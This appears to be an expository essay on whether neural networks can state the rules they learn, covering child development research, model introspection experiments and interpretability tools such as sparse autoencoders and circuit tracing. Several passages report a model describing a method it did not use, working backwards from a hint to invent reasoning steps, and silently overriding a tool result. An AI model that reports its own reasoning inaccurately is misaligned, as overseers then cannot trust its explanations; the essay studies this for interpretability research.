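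If nobody knows that C is too heavy, the plan fails at its first action. The program predicted that the hand would hold C, but a camera shows C still on A. The failed prediction came from the rule for unstacking, so an engineer can first look there for a missing condition. With MuZero, the engineer could compare the predicted hidden state with the one that *h* computes from the new image. The two might differ in thousands of numbers, none of which stands for "the hand holds C". A decoder like the one Guei and colleagues trained could show which object is in the wrong place, but not which weights in *g* caused the mistake.

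Oh argues for learning how the world works separately from what to do in it, mainly because goals can change. In Blocksworld, the goal can be replaced while the rules stay the same. A learned model can also serve new goals if its states keep enough information, but value equivalence doesn't guarantee that they will. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the more ways of acting and of valuing outcomes a model must get right, the fewer models qualify, until only the true dynamics are left. Suppose the blocks are painted, but every goal in training depended only on their letters. A model could ignore the colours and still predict every value correctly. If the new goal is to put all the red blocks on the table, its hidden states may not contain the information about which blocks are red.

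## Whether a model can state what it has learned

MuZero outputs only moves and numbers, so it can't state a rule of Go. A language model outputs text, so a user can ask it what rule it has learned, but its answer may not be accurate. Developmental psychologists observed the same problem earlier in children, who can often do something successfully before they can describe how they do it.

### Redescription in children

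Annette Karmiloff-Smith told McClelland that his balance-scale network covered only the implicit part of the problem. She called the missing part representational redescription, which *Précis of Beyond modularity* (Karmiloff-Smith, 1994) defines as a process that gradually turns information in a mind into knowledge that is explicit to that mind.

One of Karmiloff-Smith's examples is the French article "un". "Un mouchoir" can mean "a handkerchief" or "one handkerchief". As McClelland recounts her theory, a child in the first phase uses the article correctly but grasps it only implicitly. In the second phase the child begins to compare its uses, and may say "un de mouchoir" for "one handkerchief" to keep the two meanings apart. In the third phase the child drops the extra word and sounds the same as in the first phase, but the representation behind the words has changed, and the child can use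 it to plan how to refer to things across a whole conversation. Because the odd forms appear after the child already uses the article correctly, she concluded that success drives the process, not failure.

Because speech in the first and third phases sounds alike, a test has to use a new task to distinguish them. *AI, Creativity, Representational Redescription, Intentionality, Mental Life* (Dartnall, 1993) describes how Karmiloff-Smith did this with drawings. Children aged four to six could draw a man, but when she asked for a man with two heads, they commonly drew a man, added a second head, and then went on to draw a second body and legs. Children aged eight to ten could put hands on the ends of legs or draw a centaur. The older children could change the parts of a drawing routine that the younger ones could only carry out as a whole.

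In 1993 Karmiloff-Smith and Andy Clark argued that learning in a neural network ends where this process begins in people. As a remedy, they suggested that a system could copy a trained network and remove the least relevant units from the copy, leaving a smaller version to manipulate while the original stayed in use. Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, considered this the most original idea in their paper. The picture-drawing network that Do and colleagues pruned suggests that pruning can help, though the pruned network is still a set of weights.

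Abrahamsen doubted that children need a new representation. A child who can draw a man already has the concept of a leg, and might only need a new process that uses this concept to find the matching step in the routine. But such a general process should help with every skill at once, whereas Karmiloff-Smith held that each skill develops on its own timetable. Abrahamsen replied that the ages Karmiloff-Smith reported for different skills were roughly similar. Abrahamsen's account fits language models fairly well, because they already have many words for rules when they start a new task.

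### Learning to lose at poker

Lampinen and McClelland (2020), in *Transforming task representations to perform novel tasks*, built a system that can manipulate some of its own knowledge. It represents each task, such as winning at poker, by a list of numbers **z**. One network, *H*, turns this list into connection weights for another network, *f*, which then plays:

bet = *f*(hand; *W*), where *W* = *H*(**z**)

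Since **z** is just a list of numbers, a network can also learn to transform it. From games that it has practised both winning and losing, the system learns a transformation *M*, which it then applies to a new case:

**z**(lose at poker) = *M*(**z**(win at poker))

Lampinen and McClelland trained a system on five card games with eight variations each, but left out every version of poker in which the goal was to lose. On its first attempt at those versions, the system earned 85% as much as a perfect player would. The 19 people who took a similar test averaged 64%, both when they tried to win and when they tried to lose.

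In a harder test, the system had to reverse what it had learned. In one simple video game, it had always gained points for collecting red objects and lost points for collecting blue ones. When the colours were swapped, it transformed **z** and earned 88% of the best possible score. Another network, given only a description of the swapped task in a code it had learned for other tasks, scored −93% because it kept collecting the wrong colour almost every time.

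By the working definition of explicit knowledge, **z** is explicit for the system in one respect, because it is a separate unit that the system can use and change directly. A person can't read it, though. McClelland regards **z** as a more explicit version of what the weights contain, but adds that Lampinen, not the network, set up the transformations. Karmiloff-Smith thought that learners do this for themselves. She also thought that they redescribe a skill after mastering it, whereas this system learns **z** together with the skill.

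### Definitions from examples

A student who solves balance-scale problems by adding weight and distance may still recite the rule from science class that torque is weight times distance. The rule is correct for the task, but it doesn't describe how the student solves the problems, and reciting it won't improve the student's answers until they start multiplying. When a language model states a rule, we likewise have to check separately whether the rule fits the task, whether the model already works by it, and whether the model can then use the statement.

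In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further) on short Python files showing the outputs of 19 functions for particular numbers. Each function had a meaningless six-letter name, and no file contained its definition. For example, a file might show that a function turned 19 into 6. That function's definition was *x* // 3, which means "divide by 3 and round down".

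When the researchers then asked what each function computed, the model correctly defined most of the simple ones without writing out any reasoning. It could even define functions with large constants, such as *x* + 883, but had trouble with those that combined multiplication and addition. In another experiment, the model learned only the distances from places with code names like "City 50337" to cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. It named the real city behind the code name, such as Paris, 56% of the time.

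The model probably didn't work out these answers by recalling examples when it was questioned. With up to 200 examples in its prompt and no written reasoning, it did worse than after fine-tuning. So training on cases can produce a rule that the model can put into words, at least when the rule is short and of a familiar type.

This is good evidence that the definitions fit the task, but it reveals little about how the model turns 19 into 6, because Treutlein and colleagues graded the definitions against the functions that generated the data. The model might compute its answers with a patchwork of partial rules and separately recognise that the results look like division by 3. One way to find out would be to examine the inputs that the model gets wrong. If the model uses the rule it states, either that rule should explain its mistakes or something identifiable should have interfered.

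The model could also invert the functions, although it had only seen outputs follow inputs. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that it avoided the reversal curse because it already knew how to invert simple functions. When it had to apply one function to the result of another, it beat the baseline by only 6%. These results don't show that the model used its own definition, because each question came in a fresh prompt that didn't include it.

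### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

A model can state a correct method that it doesn't use. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimated the size of the sum, and a parallel path determined its last digit. An estimate of about 92 and a last digit of 5 together give 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

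Claude said it added by carrying the 1, which is a valid method but doesn't match what the researchers found inside the model. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing sums internally. The tracing captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so it can't rule out that a process more like carrying also contributes. Even so, Claude's explanation left out the two paths that the researchers did find.

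The same could be true of *x* // 3. To find out whether a model describes its own workings, researchers need a task for which people have not already given a plausible explanation, and evidence that the description and the behaviour have a common cause.

### Describing a trained disposition

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to behave in a certain way could describe that behaviour without being trained to do so. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues investigated the cause in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). They trained one model to prefer a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller, certain one. When asked afterwards whether it preferred risk or safety, it consistently described itself as risk-seeking. Another model, trained to write insecure code, described its code as insecure in about 85% of its answers.

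The researchers then kept the original weights unchanged and searched for a single list of numbers that would make a model produce the trained behaviour when added to its activations. Adding this list also produced the self-descriptions about as often as fine-tuning had, so the behaviour and its description seem to share a cause.

That cause may be as simple as a constant push towards risk, which could make a model both choose the gamble and answer "risk" without examining its choices. The lists for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and neither was much use for producing the description that went with the other. Bozoukov and colleagues concluded that the models had separate, local forms of self-description and no unified self-awareness.

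### Gregor Samsa's washing machine

The best evidence that a model can report the rule it uses comes from Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They invented 100 characters, each with random preferences about one kind of product, and fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-32B, to choose for them. "Gregor Samsa", for instance, might be shopping for a washing machine. Each character valued an option by the formula

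*U* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where *x*ᵢ is the option's value on attribute *i*, such as noise or price, and *p*ᵢ is how much the character cares about that attribute, from −100 to 100. The division puts every attribute on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose Samsa's *p* is −100 for noise and −40 for price, and nothing else matters. A quiet, expensive machine at 0.2 for noise and 0.9 for price scores −20 − 36 = −56. A loud, cheap one at 0.7 and 0.1 scores −70 − 4 = −74, so Samsa should take the quiet one. Training showed the model only which option to pick. Because the preferences were random, it couldn't guess them from common sense.

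The researchers had not trained the model to report anything, but in separate prompts they asked it how heavily it weighted each attribute. They compared its answers with the weightings they had inferred from its actual choices, so an accurate report had to match the model's behaviour even where that differed from the intended preferences. After 1,000 training steps, the choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but the reports correlated with the choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

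This looks a little like Karmiloff-Smith's theory, in which mastery comes before description. The resemblance is loose, since the same training continued throughout and a large Gemma model learned to report accurately without such a delay. By disabling the newly trained parts of Qwen layer by layer, the researchers found that its preferences took effect five or six layers earlier by the time its reports became accurate. A smaller Qwen model reported poorly when training could change all 40 of its layers, and markedly better when it could change only the first 10, 15 or 20. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that when preferences are stored in layers that come too late, the mechanism that puts things into words cannot use them. Much the same problem arose with Lena Hart's new country, which the model could name but not reason from.

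To test for a common cause, they trained 32 pairs of models. The models in each pair chose almost equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. They then switched on only the newly trained parts that mattered most for one task, choosing or reporting, and measured how much of the model's behaviour on the other task returned. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts for the same recovery, so their choices and reports relied much more on the same weights.

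The result covers only one kind of rule, a weighted sum of five numbers. The overlap in weights distinguished the groups better than it distinguished individual models. A few models that reported accurately had little overlap, and they may have reached the right description in another way. Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion weights tended to report the reverse of what they did, and nobody has explained why.

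### Noticing an injected thought

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models can report a passing inner state. Lindsey recorded the activations that text in capital letters produced, subtracted the activations that an ordinary prompt produced, and added the difference to Claude's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did, and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting, before its own output could have provided a clue. Under the best conditions, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time.

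In another test, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Claude's response and then asked Claude about it. Claude called the word an accident. But when Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the activations before the word, Claude accepted it as intended. This suggests that Claude checked its earlier activations, though Lindsey describes all these abilities as highly unreliable.

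In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) suggest instead that models notice only that something is odd. They added trials in which they injected nothing and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but both also labelled many of these trials as injections. They still couldn't tell the two apart when given a separate option for a manipulated prompt. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, and noticing oddness wouldn't explain how Claude named the concept. But they are right that detection alone proves little, since a one-line program could report tampering whenever the activations grew unusually large.

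Some apparent self-knowledge needs no inner access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses models that estimate their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choice is. A model that has just written a "crazy" sentence tends to report a high temperature whatever the setting, and another model that reads the same text estimates the temperature just as well. However, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. A model could do this by internally simulating the situation and reporting the result, without stating a rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed.

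Even the favourable results give little evidence about whether a model can state the rules it has learned. An injected thought lasts only a moment, and a model that notices one shows at most that an inner state can affect its report of that state. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* goes further because the model reported a stable rule that governed its choices.

### Using the statement afterwards

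No model in these experiments went on to use its report. The obvious place to look for a model doing so is its written reasoning. If Claude writes out the carrying method digit by digit, its later steps can depend on the digits it has written. The schoolbook account may then describe how it actually works, though this isn't guaranteed. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the square root of 0.64, they found the written intermediate step inside the model as well. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, they could find no trace of the calculation Claude claimed to have done. Given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to it. A researcher can test whether an answer depends on a written step by changing the step and checking whether the answer changes too.

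Someone could give the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 a version of the two-headed man test by putting its definition, *x* // 3, in the prompt and asking it to apply the same function but round up, so that 19 gives 7. If it succeeded, it would have used its statement to do something that wasn't in its training. But the change would last only as long as the text stayed in the prompt. In a new conversation, the weights would still turn 19 into 6, and the model would have to write out the definition again. Karmiloff-Smith's children, by contrast, kept the new representation alongside the old skill.

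## What an explicit statement of a regularity must contain

Suppose someone saves GPT-3.5's definition, *x* // 3, in a file. A colleague who opens the file a year later can't tell what *x* stands for, whether the definition holds for negative numbers, how anyone arrived at it, or whether the model calculates that way. These gaps make the definition hard to use, even though it is easy to read. To work out what else to record, we can ask what information each use of the definition requires.

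### Variables that range over cases

Belle (2023), in *Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI*, explains what variables add with an example about smoking. Let S(*x*) mean that *x* smokes, and F(*x*, *y*) that *x* is a friend of *y*. Without variables, a rule about influence covers one pair of people:

S(Alice) and F(Alice, Bob) → S(Bob)

With variables, one line covers everyone:

for all *x* and *y*: S(*x*) and F(*x*, *y*) → S(*y*)

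A group of 100 people contains 9,900 such pairs, counting Alice's influence on Bob separately from Bob's on Alice. Without variables, each pair needs its own rule, and adding one person to the group requires 200 more. The 625-line table for the balance scale has the same defect, because no line applies to a longer beam.

To use variables, a system has to assign each one a value and keep track of the assignments. This is called variable binding. An ordinary computer does it by storing each value at an address in memory. Critics of neural networks long doubted that a network could do it without a similar memory built in.

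Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer on 17-line programs with lines such as "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j". The network had to give the value of the variable named on the last line. That variable could be up to four steps away from a number, and many of the other lines were distractions. At first the network guessed digits and got about 12% right. It then reached 56% by favouring numbers on the first two lines, where the answer often was. By the end of training it got over 99.9% of new programs right.

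To find out how the network does this, the researchers changed the starting number in a copy of a program and moved activations from that run into the run on the original program. In most kinds of program, moving activations at points along the chain from "w" to "2" made the network answer with the new number. When the answer was on the first line, the network often still used its old shortcut. Weights can therefore hold a general procedure for binding variables, but the bindings themselves are only activations, and the researchers needed experiments like these to find the procedure.

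### Conditions, combination and evidence

*Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) takes an example from the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz. All the peoples known to the ancient Greeks and Romans had seen day turn to night and back within 24 hours, but this rule fails on Nova Zembla, in the Arctic. More observations from Athens would never have revealed the exception, but the paper explains that the theory of a rotating earth does. Tides, pendulums and projectiles also support the corrected rule, because they confirm Newton's theory, which implies it.

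Shortening a statement can also remove a condition. Gao and colleagues give the example of a user who doesn't want work reminders in the evening. If a program condenses this to "dislikes talking about work", the new statement is simpler and covers more cases, but it is wrong.

A statement is useful largely because it can be combined with others. The torque rule and the fact that a litre of water weighs about a kilogram together imply that two litres hung 3 metres from the fulcrum will tip the balance against five kilograms at 1 metre. This works only if "weight" means the same thing in both statements and the units match. Any uncertainty in the statements must also carry over to the conclusion. In one of Belle's examples, the smoking rule holds with a probability of 4/5 and Alice smokes with a probability of 2/3, so the probability that she has influenced her friend Bob to smoke is 8/15.

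In first-order logic, the standard logic with variables and words like "all" and "some", a program can combine stored statements to eventually confirm any conclusion that follows from them, but it may run forever if the conclusion doesn't follow. Designers therefore often use a language that can express less but lets the program answer sooner.

A statement without a source is hard to correct. Gao and colleagues warn that a program that merges ten copies of one report may count them as ten pieces of evidence. If the report turns out to be wrong, finding every conclusion that relied on it requires a record of where each conclusion came from.

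### Links to the world and to a system

Someone who knows only that *w*ₗ*d*ₗ is greater than *w*ᵣ*d*ᵣ can't predict what any beam will do. They also need instructions for measuring each quantity, such as counting the weights on the left peg to get *w*ₗ and measuring the distance from that peg to the fulcrum to get *d*ₗ.

If the statement is meant to explain how a network works, it also needs evidence that the network uses it. Researchers usually get this evidence by swapping activations, as Wu and colleagues did. They match part of the network's activity to a variable in a proposed algorithm, change that activity, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The result depends heavily on how they match the two.

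Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that almost any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the matching can be. They demonstrated this on language models with random weights, which could not complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They still found a matching that passed the swapping test 100% of the time, because the matching itself performed the computation that they would otherwise have attributed to the network.

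Allowing only linear matchings avoids this problem, but they can miss information stored nonlinearly, as linear probes can. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. A sensible precaution is to choose the kind of matching in advance and run the same test on an untrained network. If the untrained network also passes, the result is not evidence of what the trained network learned.

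### A record for the torque rule

Gao and colleagues list six properties of explicit knowledge that implicit knowledge lacks or has only weakly. Explicit knowledge is inspectable, because a person or program can read it, and editable, because someone can correct one unit without retraining a model. It is composable, so units can form longer chains of reasoning, and transmissible to a person, another system or a newer model. It is verifiable against new data. It is also attributable, because it can carry a record of its origin.

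The contrast between implicit and explicit knowledge is least clear for verification, because anyone can test a network's predictions on new data. But a wrong prediction doesn't show which piece of the network's knowledge was wrong.

To secure these properties, Gao and colleagues propose storing each unit of knowledge as

κ = (*c*, *f*, *C*, π, ρ),

where *c* is the content, *f* its form, *C* the conditions under which it holds, π its provenance (where it came from) and ρ its status. For the balance scale, the record might look like this:

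| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Content | For all values: the left side goes down if *w*ₗ*d*ₗ > *w*ᵣ*d*ᵣ, the right side if *w*ₗ*d*ₗ < *w*ᵣ*d*ᵣ, and the beam balances if they are equal. Here *w* is the number of weights on a side and *d* is their distance from the fulcrum. |
| Form | Algebra, with the symbols explained in English |
| Conditions | A rigid beam that balances when empty, identical weights, one peg in use on each side. Exception: if one arm is heavier, add its torque to that side. |
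| Provenance | The law of the lever, known since antiquity and derivable from Newton's mechanics |
| Status | Established for physical beams |

Instructions for measuring each symbol fit under content, and experimental evidence that a system uses the rule fits under status, since the format has no separate field for either.

The same content would need a different record if it were a claim about McClelland's network. Its provenance would be tests of the network, and its status would be "rejected", because the network never mastered the torque rule. Gao and colleagues warn of the opposite case, in which a rule describes a model faithfully but the model is wrong about the world. If a record doesn't specify whether it describes beams or a network, readers may assume that a rule that is true of one is true of the other.

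### Whether "tree" means tree

AI alignment theorist John Wentworth argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that readable models owe much of their clarity to their labels. His example diagram shows the season affecting both rain and sprinkler use, either of which makes the pavement wet and therefore slippery. A program using the diagram would behave identically if random strings replaced its words, and the same mathematics could describe how room temperature and exercise affect sleep. Wentworth concludes that a variable labelled "tree" is no easier to check than a unit in a neural network.

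This worry is old in AI. *Truly Part of You*, from Read the Sequences, reports that the computer scientist Drew McDermott advised programmers to rename a symbol such as STATE-OF-MIND to G1073 and see whether they still admired their system.

A label can mislead even when it seems to fit the evidence. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a language model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands. Each unit in the autoencoder supplies one direction, which ideally stands for one feature. In an autoencoder for Google's Gemma-2-2B, one unit activated on words that start with S but not on "short", although the model could spell that word. A separate unit for "short" had taken over the information about the word's first letter. Training rewards the autoencoder for using few units at a time, which favors representing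 "short" with one unit instead of two.

Chanin and colleagues found this problem in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes how a standard benchmark now scores it. If the main unit misses "short", "small" and "sound" out of ten words starting with S, and other units fully compensate, the score is 30%. Looking only at the words that activate a unit would never reveal the words it misses.

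Wentworth is right that a symbol's name doesn't prove what it tracks, but people can test this, and testing is much easier when there are few symbols. One reader of the essay replied that a model with five unlabelled parameters is plainly easier to interpret than one with 5,000. Someone with a rain gauge and a view of the pavement could probably work out what the sprinkler diagram's five variables stand for. Still, writing knowledge as symbols doesn't by itself give it meaning, and a huge symbolic model could be as obscure as a network.

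In some cases, mathematics guarantees that a variable in one system has a counterpart in another. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the example of a gas at an even temperature. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two separate portions of the gas, but Alice explains what the portions have in common by their temperature and Bob explains it by some other variable. Alice can work out the temperature from either portion alone, and once she knows it, she learns nothing more about one portion from the details of the other. Bob's variable must determine everything the portions share, including the temperature.

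Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice can be sure that such a translation exists only if her variable meets both conditions, at least approximately, and many variables don't. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on their predictions and on how to divide up what they observe, and it doesn't provide the translation itself.

### Rules for applying rules

Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them and may still play badly, because he doesn't notice when a maxim applies or see how to follow it. A further rule about when to apply the maxims wouldn't help, since the opponent would have to apply that rule too. In a similar case, which Ryle borrowed from Lewis Carroll, a pupil accepts the premises of an argument but doesn't see that the conclusion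 follows. The teacher adds, "If the premises are true, the conclusion is true." The pupil accepts this too, but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows.

Michael Polanyi held that people know more than they can tell, and Hubert Dreyfus used related arguments against early AI researchers, who he thought mistook expertise for rule-following. According to *Deep Learning and Knowledge*, the builders of expert systems in the 1970s asked skilled people for their rules and found that many couldn't state any.

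For a machine, the regress stops at the hardware, because a processor, like Dennett's pocket calculator, adds without consulting a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a related proposal by Carlotta Pavese, in which a system grasps a task practically by breaking it into steps it can already carry out. For the torque rule, these steps are reading four numbers, multiplying and comparing.

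*Problems with Intellectualism* argues that automatic mechanisms can't rescue the view that skill consists in knowing truths. But someone can write down the torque rule without holding that view. Ryle himself accepted that logicians can extract formulas from good reasoning and teach them to novices.

The remaining objection is that every statement depends on abilities it doesn't contain. Before anyone can multiply, someone has to recognise a seesaw as a beam and notice that the rule is relevant. A system built on explicit rules still needs a component that does this, which may well be a neural network. Ryle also dismissed the idea that a skilled but untaught chess player knows the maxims "implicitly". Calling the contents of weights implicit knowledge doesn't commit anyone to that idea, but his point is a useful warning that a network may play well without containing any maxims to extract.

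### When no short statement exists

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) measures the complexity of a system by the length of the shortest program that gives the same outputs. Any explanation shorter than that must be wrong for some input, since otherwise it would be a shorter program. Rao also proves that the length needed can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, even for functions whose output changes only gradually. For example, dividing each input into ten ranges gives 100 combinations for two inputs and ten billion for ten.

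These results concern the function that a network computes, which may be far simpler than the network, as with the transformer that learned addition modulo 113. Rao proved that local explanations, which cover only some of the cases, can be much simpler than general ones and still accurate within their range. For example, "the side with more weights goes down" is wrong as a general rule for the balance scale, but it is right for all 125 problems with equal distances, if equal weights are taken to balance. Even where no general rule exists, people may be able to check the pieces, just as they can check a line of a phone book without being able to summarise the book.

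Cases are harder when thousands of numbers matter only in combination, as they may in recognising handwritten digits, because a person can't check the numbers one at a time. We must then choose between a short statement with a known error rate and a complete one that only a program can check. Rao draws the same conclusion for regulators, who can't have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once.

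### Questions for any proposed method

- Does the statement cover new cases through variables, or does it list the cases one by one?
- Under what conditions does it hold, and what happens to those conditions when someone merges or shortens it?
- Which other statements can it be combined with, and how much computation does that take?
- What independent evidence supports it, and can a correction reach the conclusions drawn from it?
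- How does one measure each symbol, and has anyone looked for cases that the symbol misses?
- If it is meant to explain a network, did interventions change the output as predicted, and would an untrained network have passed the same test?
- Who can use it, and what must they already be able to do?
- How often is it wrong, and how much longer would it have to be to avoid those errors?

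## Extracting knowledge from networks and training networks to be readable

Anyone can write a record for the torque rule, because people have known the rule since antiquity. If a regularity is known only from its presence in a trained network, then before anyone can write a record for it, someone has to extract it or train the network so that its workings are easier to read.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) connects today's extraction methods with work from the early 1990s that turned small recurrent networks into finite automata. An automaton is a list of states with a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. To extract one, a researcher runs the network on many strings, treats similar patterns of activity as one state, and records which state follows which. If the network checks whether a binary string contains an even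 number of ones, an automaton with two states and four table entries describes what it does for strings of any length.

A language model has far too many patterns of activity for such a table. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the usual approach today as a cycle in which researchers split the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess against the model's behaviour.

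### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder takes a model's activations **h** at one position in the text, computes a strength *f*ᵢ for each direction in a long list, and adds the directions together in those proportions:

**f** = ReLU(*E***h** + **b**)

**h**′ = *D***f** + **c**

Each column of *D* is one direction, usually with length 1. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, **b** and **c** to minimise

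*L* = ‖**h** − **h**′‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second favours using few directions at a time, and λ sets how much that counts.

The three features that shared two dimensions in superposition show what the second term does. When A and B are both on, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). Strengths of 1, 1 and 0 for A, B and C reproduce this, but so do 2, 2 and 1, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel. The penalty favours the first answer, which is correct. But if the list also contains the direction (0.5, 0.87), that direction alone, at strength 1, is enough. Training may therefore produce a unit for "A and B" when the two often occur together. The unit for "short" took over the information about the word's first letter in a similar way.

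The objective doesn't require the directions to be readable. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a person or a model has to name each direction afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Researchers then check how well the name predicts the direction's activity on other text. A name can pass this check even if it describes only something that tends to occur alongside the real feature.

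Reconstruction also loses a lot. When researchers replaced one layer of GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million units, the model predicted text only as well as it had after 10% of its training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as one of the few comparable figures. Autoencoders may miss some features altogether. Linear probes can read the board from a network trained on Othello moves, but *Sparse Transformer* (2026) cites a test in which sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 features of the board. Hu and colleagues report that autoencoders trained separately on the same model can differ in their individual features, even when the features together cover much the same space.

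Even a perfect list of features would leave out how they interact. For the balance scale, the list might contain "three weights on the left", "distance 4 on the left" and "left side goes down". The same list would fit both a network that multiplies weight by distance and one that adds them.

### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing adds the interactions. It relies on transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict the output of a feed-forward step from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. Putting transcoders in place of the feed-forward steps gives a replacement model that computes with features instead of the original hidden units. Tracing one answer then works as follows:

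1. Run the original model on a prompt and record where each attention step looks.
2. Run the replacement model with the same attention patterns, and add back its remaining errors so that the output matches the original.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, this is the feature's activation multiplied by a constant.
4. Draw the largest contributions as a graph, then change some of the features inside the original model to see whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

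Šekrst and Geld describe a well-known case from 2025 in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and the graph showed a feature for Texas becoming active as an intermediate step. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the graph reflects the model's computation, because the new answer came from the original model. A replacement model that badly misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't occur in the original.

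In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used the method on a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model a calculation whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. Claude answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The graph showed that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and that a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92".

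Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who published the Dallas example, found that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph also covers only one prompt and doesn't explain the attention patterns it takes as given. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), the connections between features that hold across all prompts are too noisy to give clean circuits. The Dallas graph therefore shows how features interact in one case. To turn it into a rule about cities, states and capitals, someone would have to show that the same connections work for Oakland.

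### Splitting up the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues work with the weights, which are the same for every prompt. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

*W* = Σ_c **u**_c **v**_cᵀ + Δ

Each part measures how far the activations point along **v**_c, then writes that amount in the direction **u**_c. Δ is the remainder of the matrix after subtracting the parts. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, so features in superposition can have separate parts.

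There are endless ways to split a matrix like this. The method looks for one in which the model needs only a few parts at a time. A second network estimates which parts the model needs at each position in the text. Training then weakens the other parts, sometimes at random and sometimes in the combination that does the most damage, and penalises any change in the model's output. The combinations matter because two parts might cancel each other. Removing both would then leave the output the same, but neither is unused, because removing only one would change it.

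The researchers applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. The model used about 10,000 parts overall and an average of 205 at each position. One part responds to verbs such as "is" and works with another to detect "it" followed by such a verb. The researchers could also use the parts to rewrite by hand how the model predicts emotions.

The split is only roughly faithful. Using only the parts the method marked as needed raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original had reached after 8–12% of its training. That resembles the GPT-4 figure, but here the parts replace nearly all the layers of a small model instead of one layer of a huge one. A short search for damaging combinations changed the output moderately, and a longer search ruined it.

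An earlier version of the method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), worked on toy models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended it to GPT-2 small and located parts of the model that correspond to concepts such as "golf" and "basketball". *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies a related method to models as large as Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights.

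### Putting activations into words

A natural language autoencoder uses English in place of a list of directions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives activations **h** where it would normally receive a word, and writes a short description *z*. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activations. Both train to minimise the average of

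‖**h** − *R*(*z*)‖²,

where *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's output. Descriptions that allow a better reconstruction earn the verbaliser a higher reward.

This objective doesn't require sensible English, so both copies are first trained on summaries written by Claude, and a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to that style. The resulting descriptions account for 60–80% of the variation in the activations. Paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowers this figure only slightly, which suggests that the descriptions don't rely on a hidden code.

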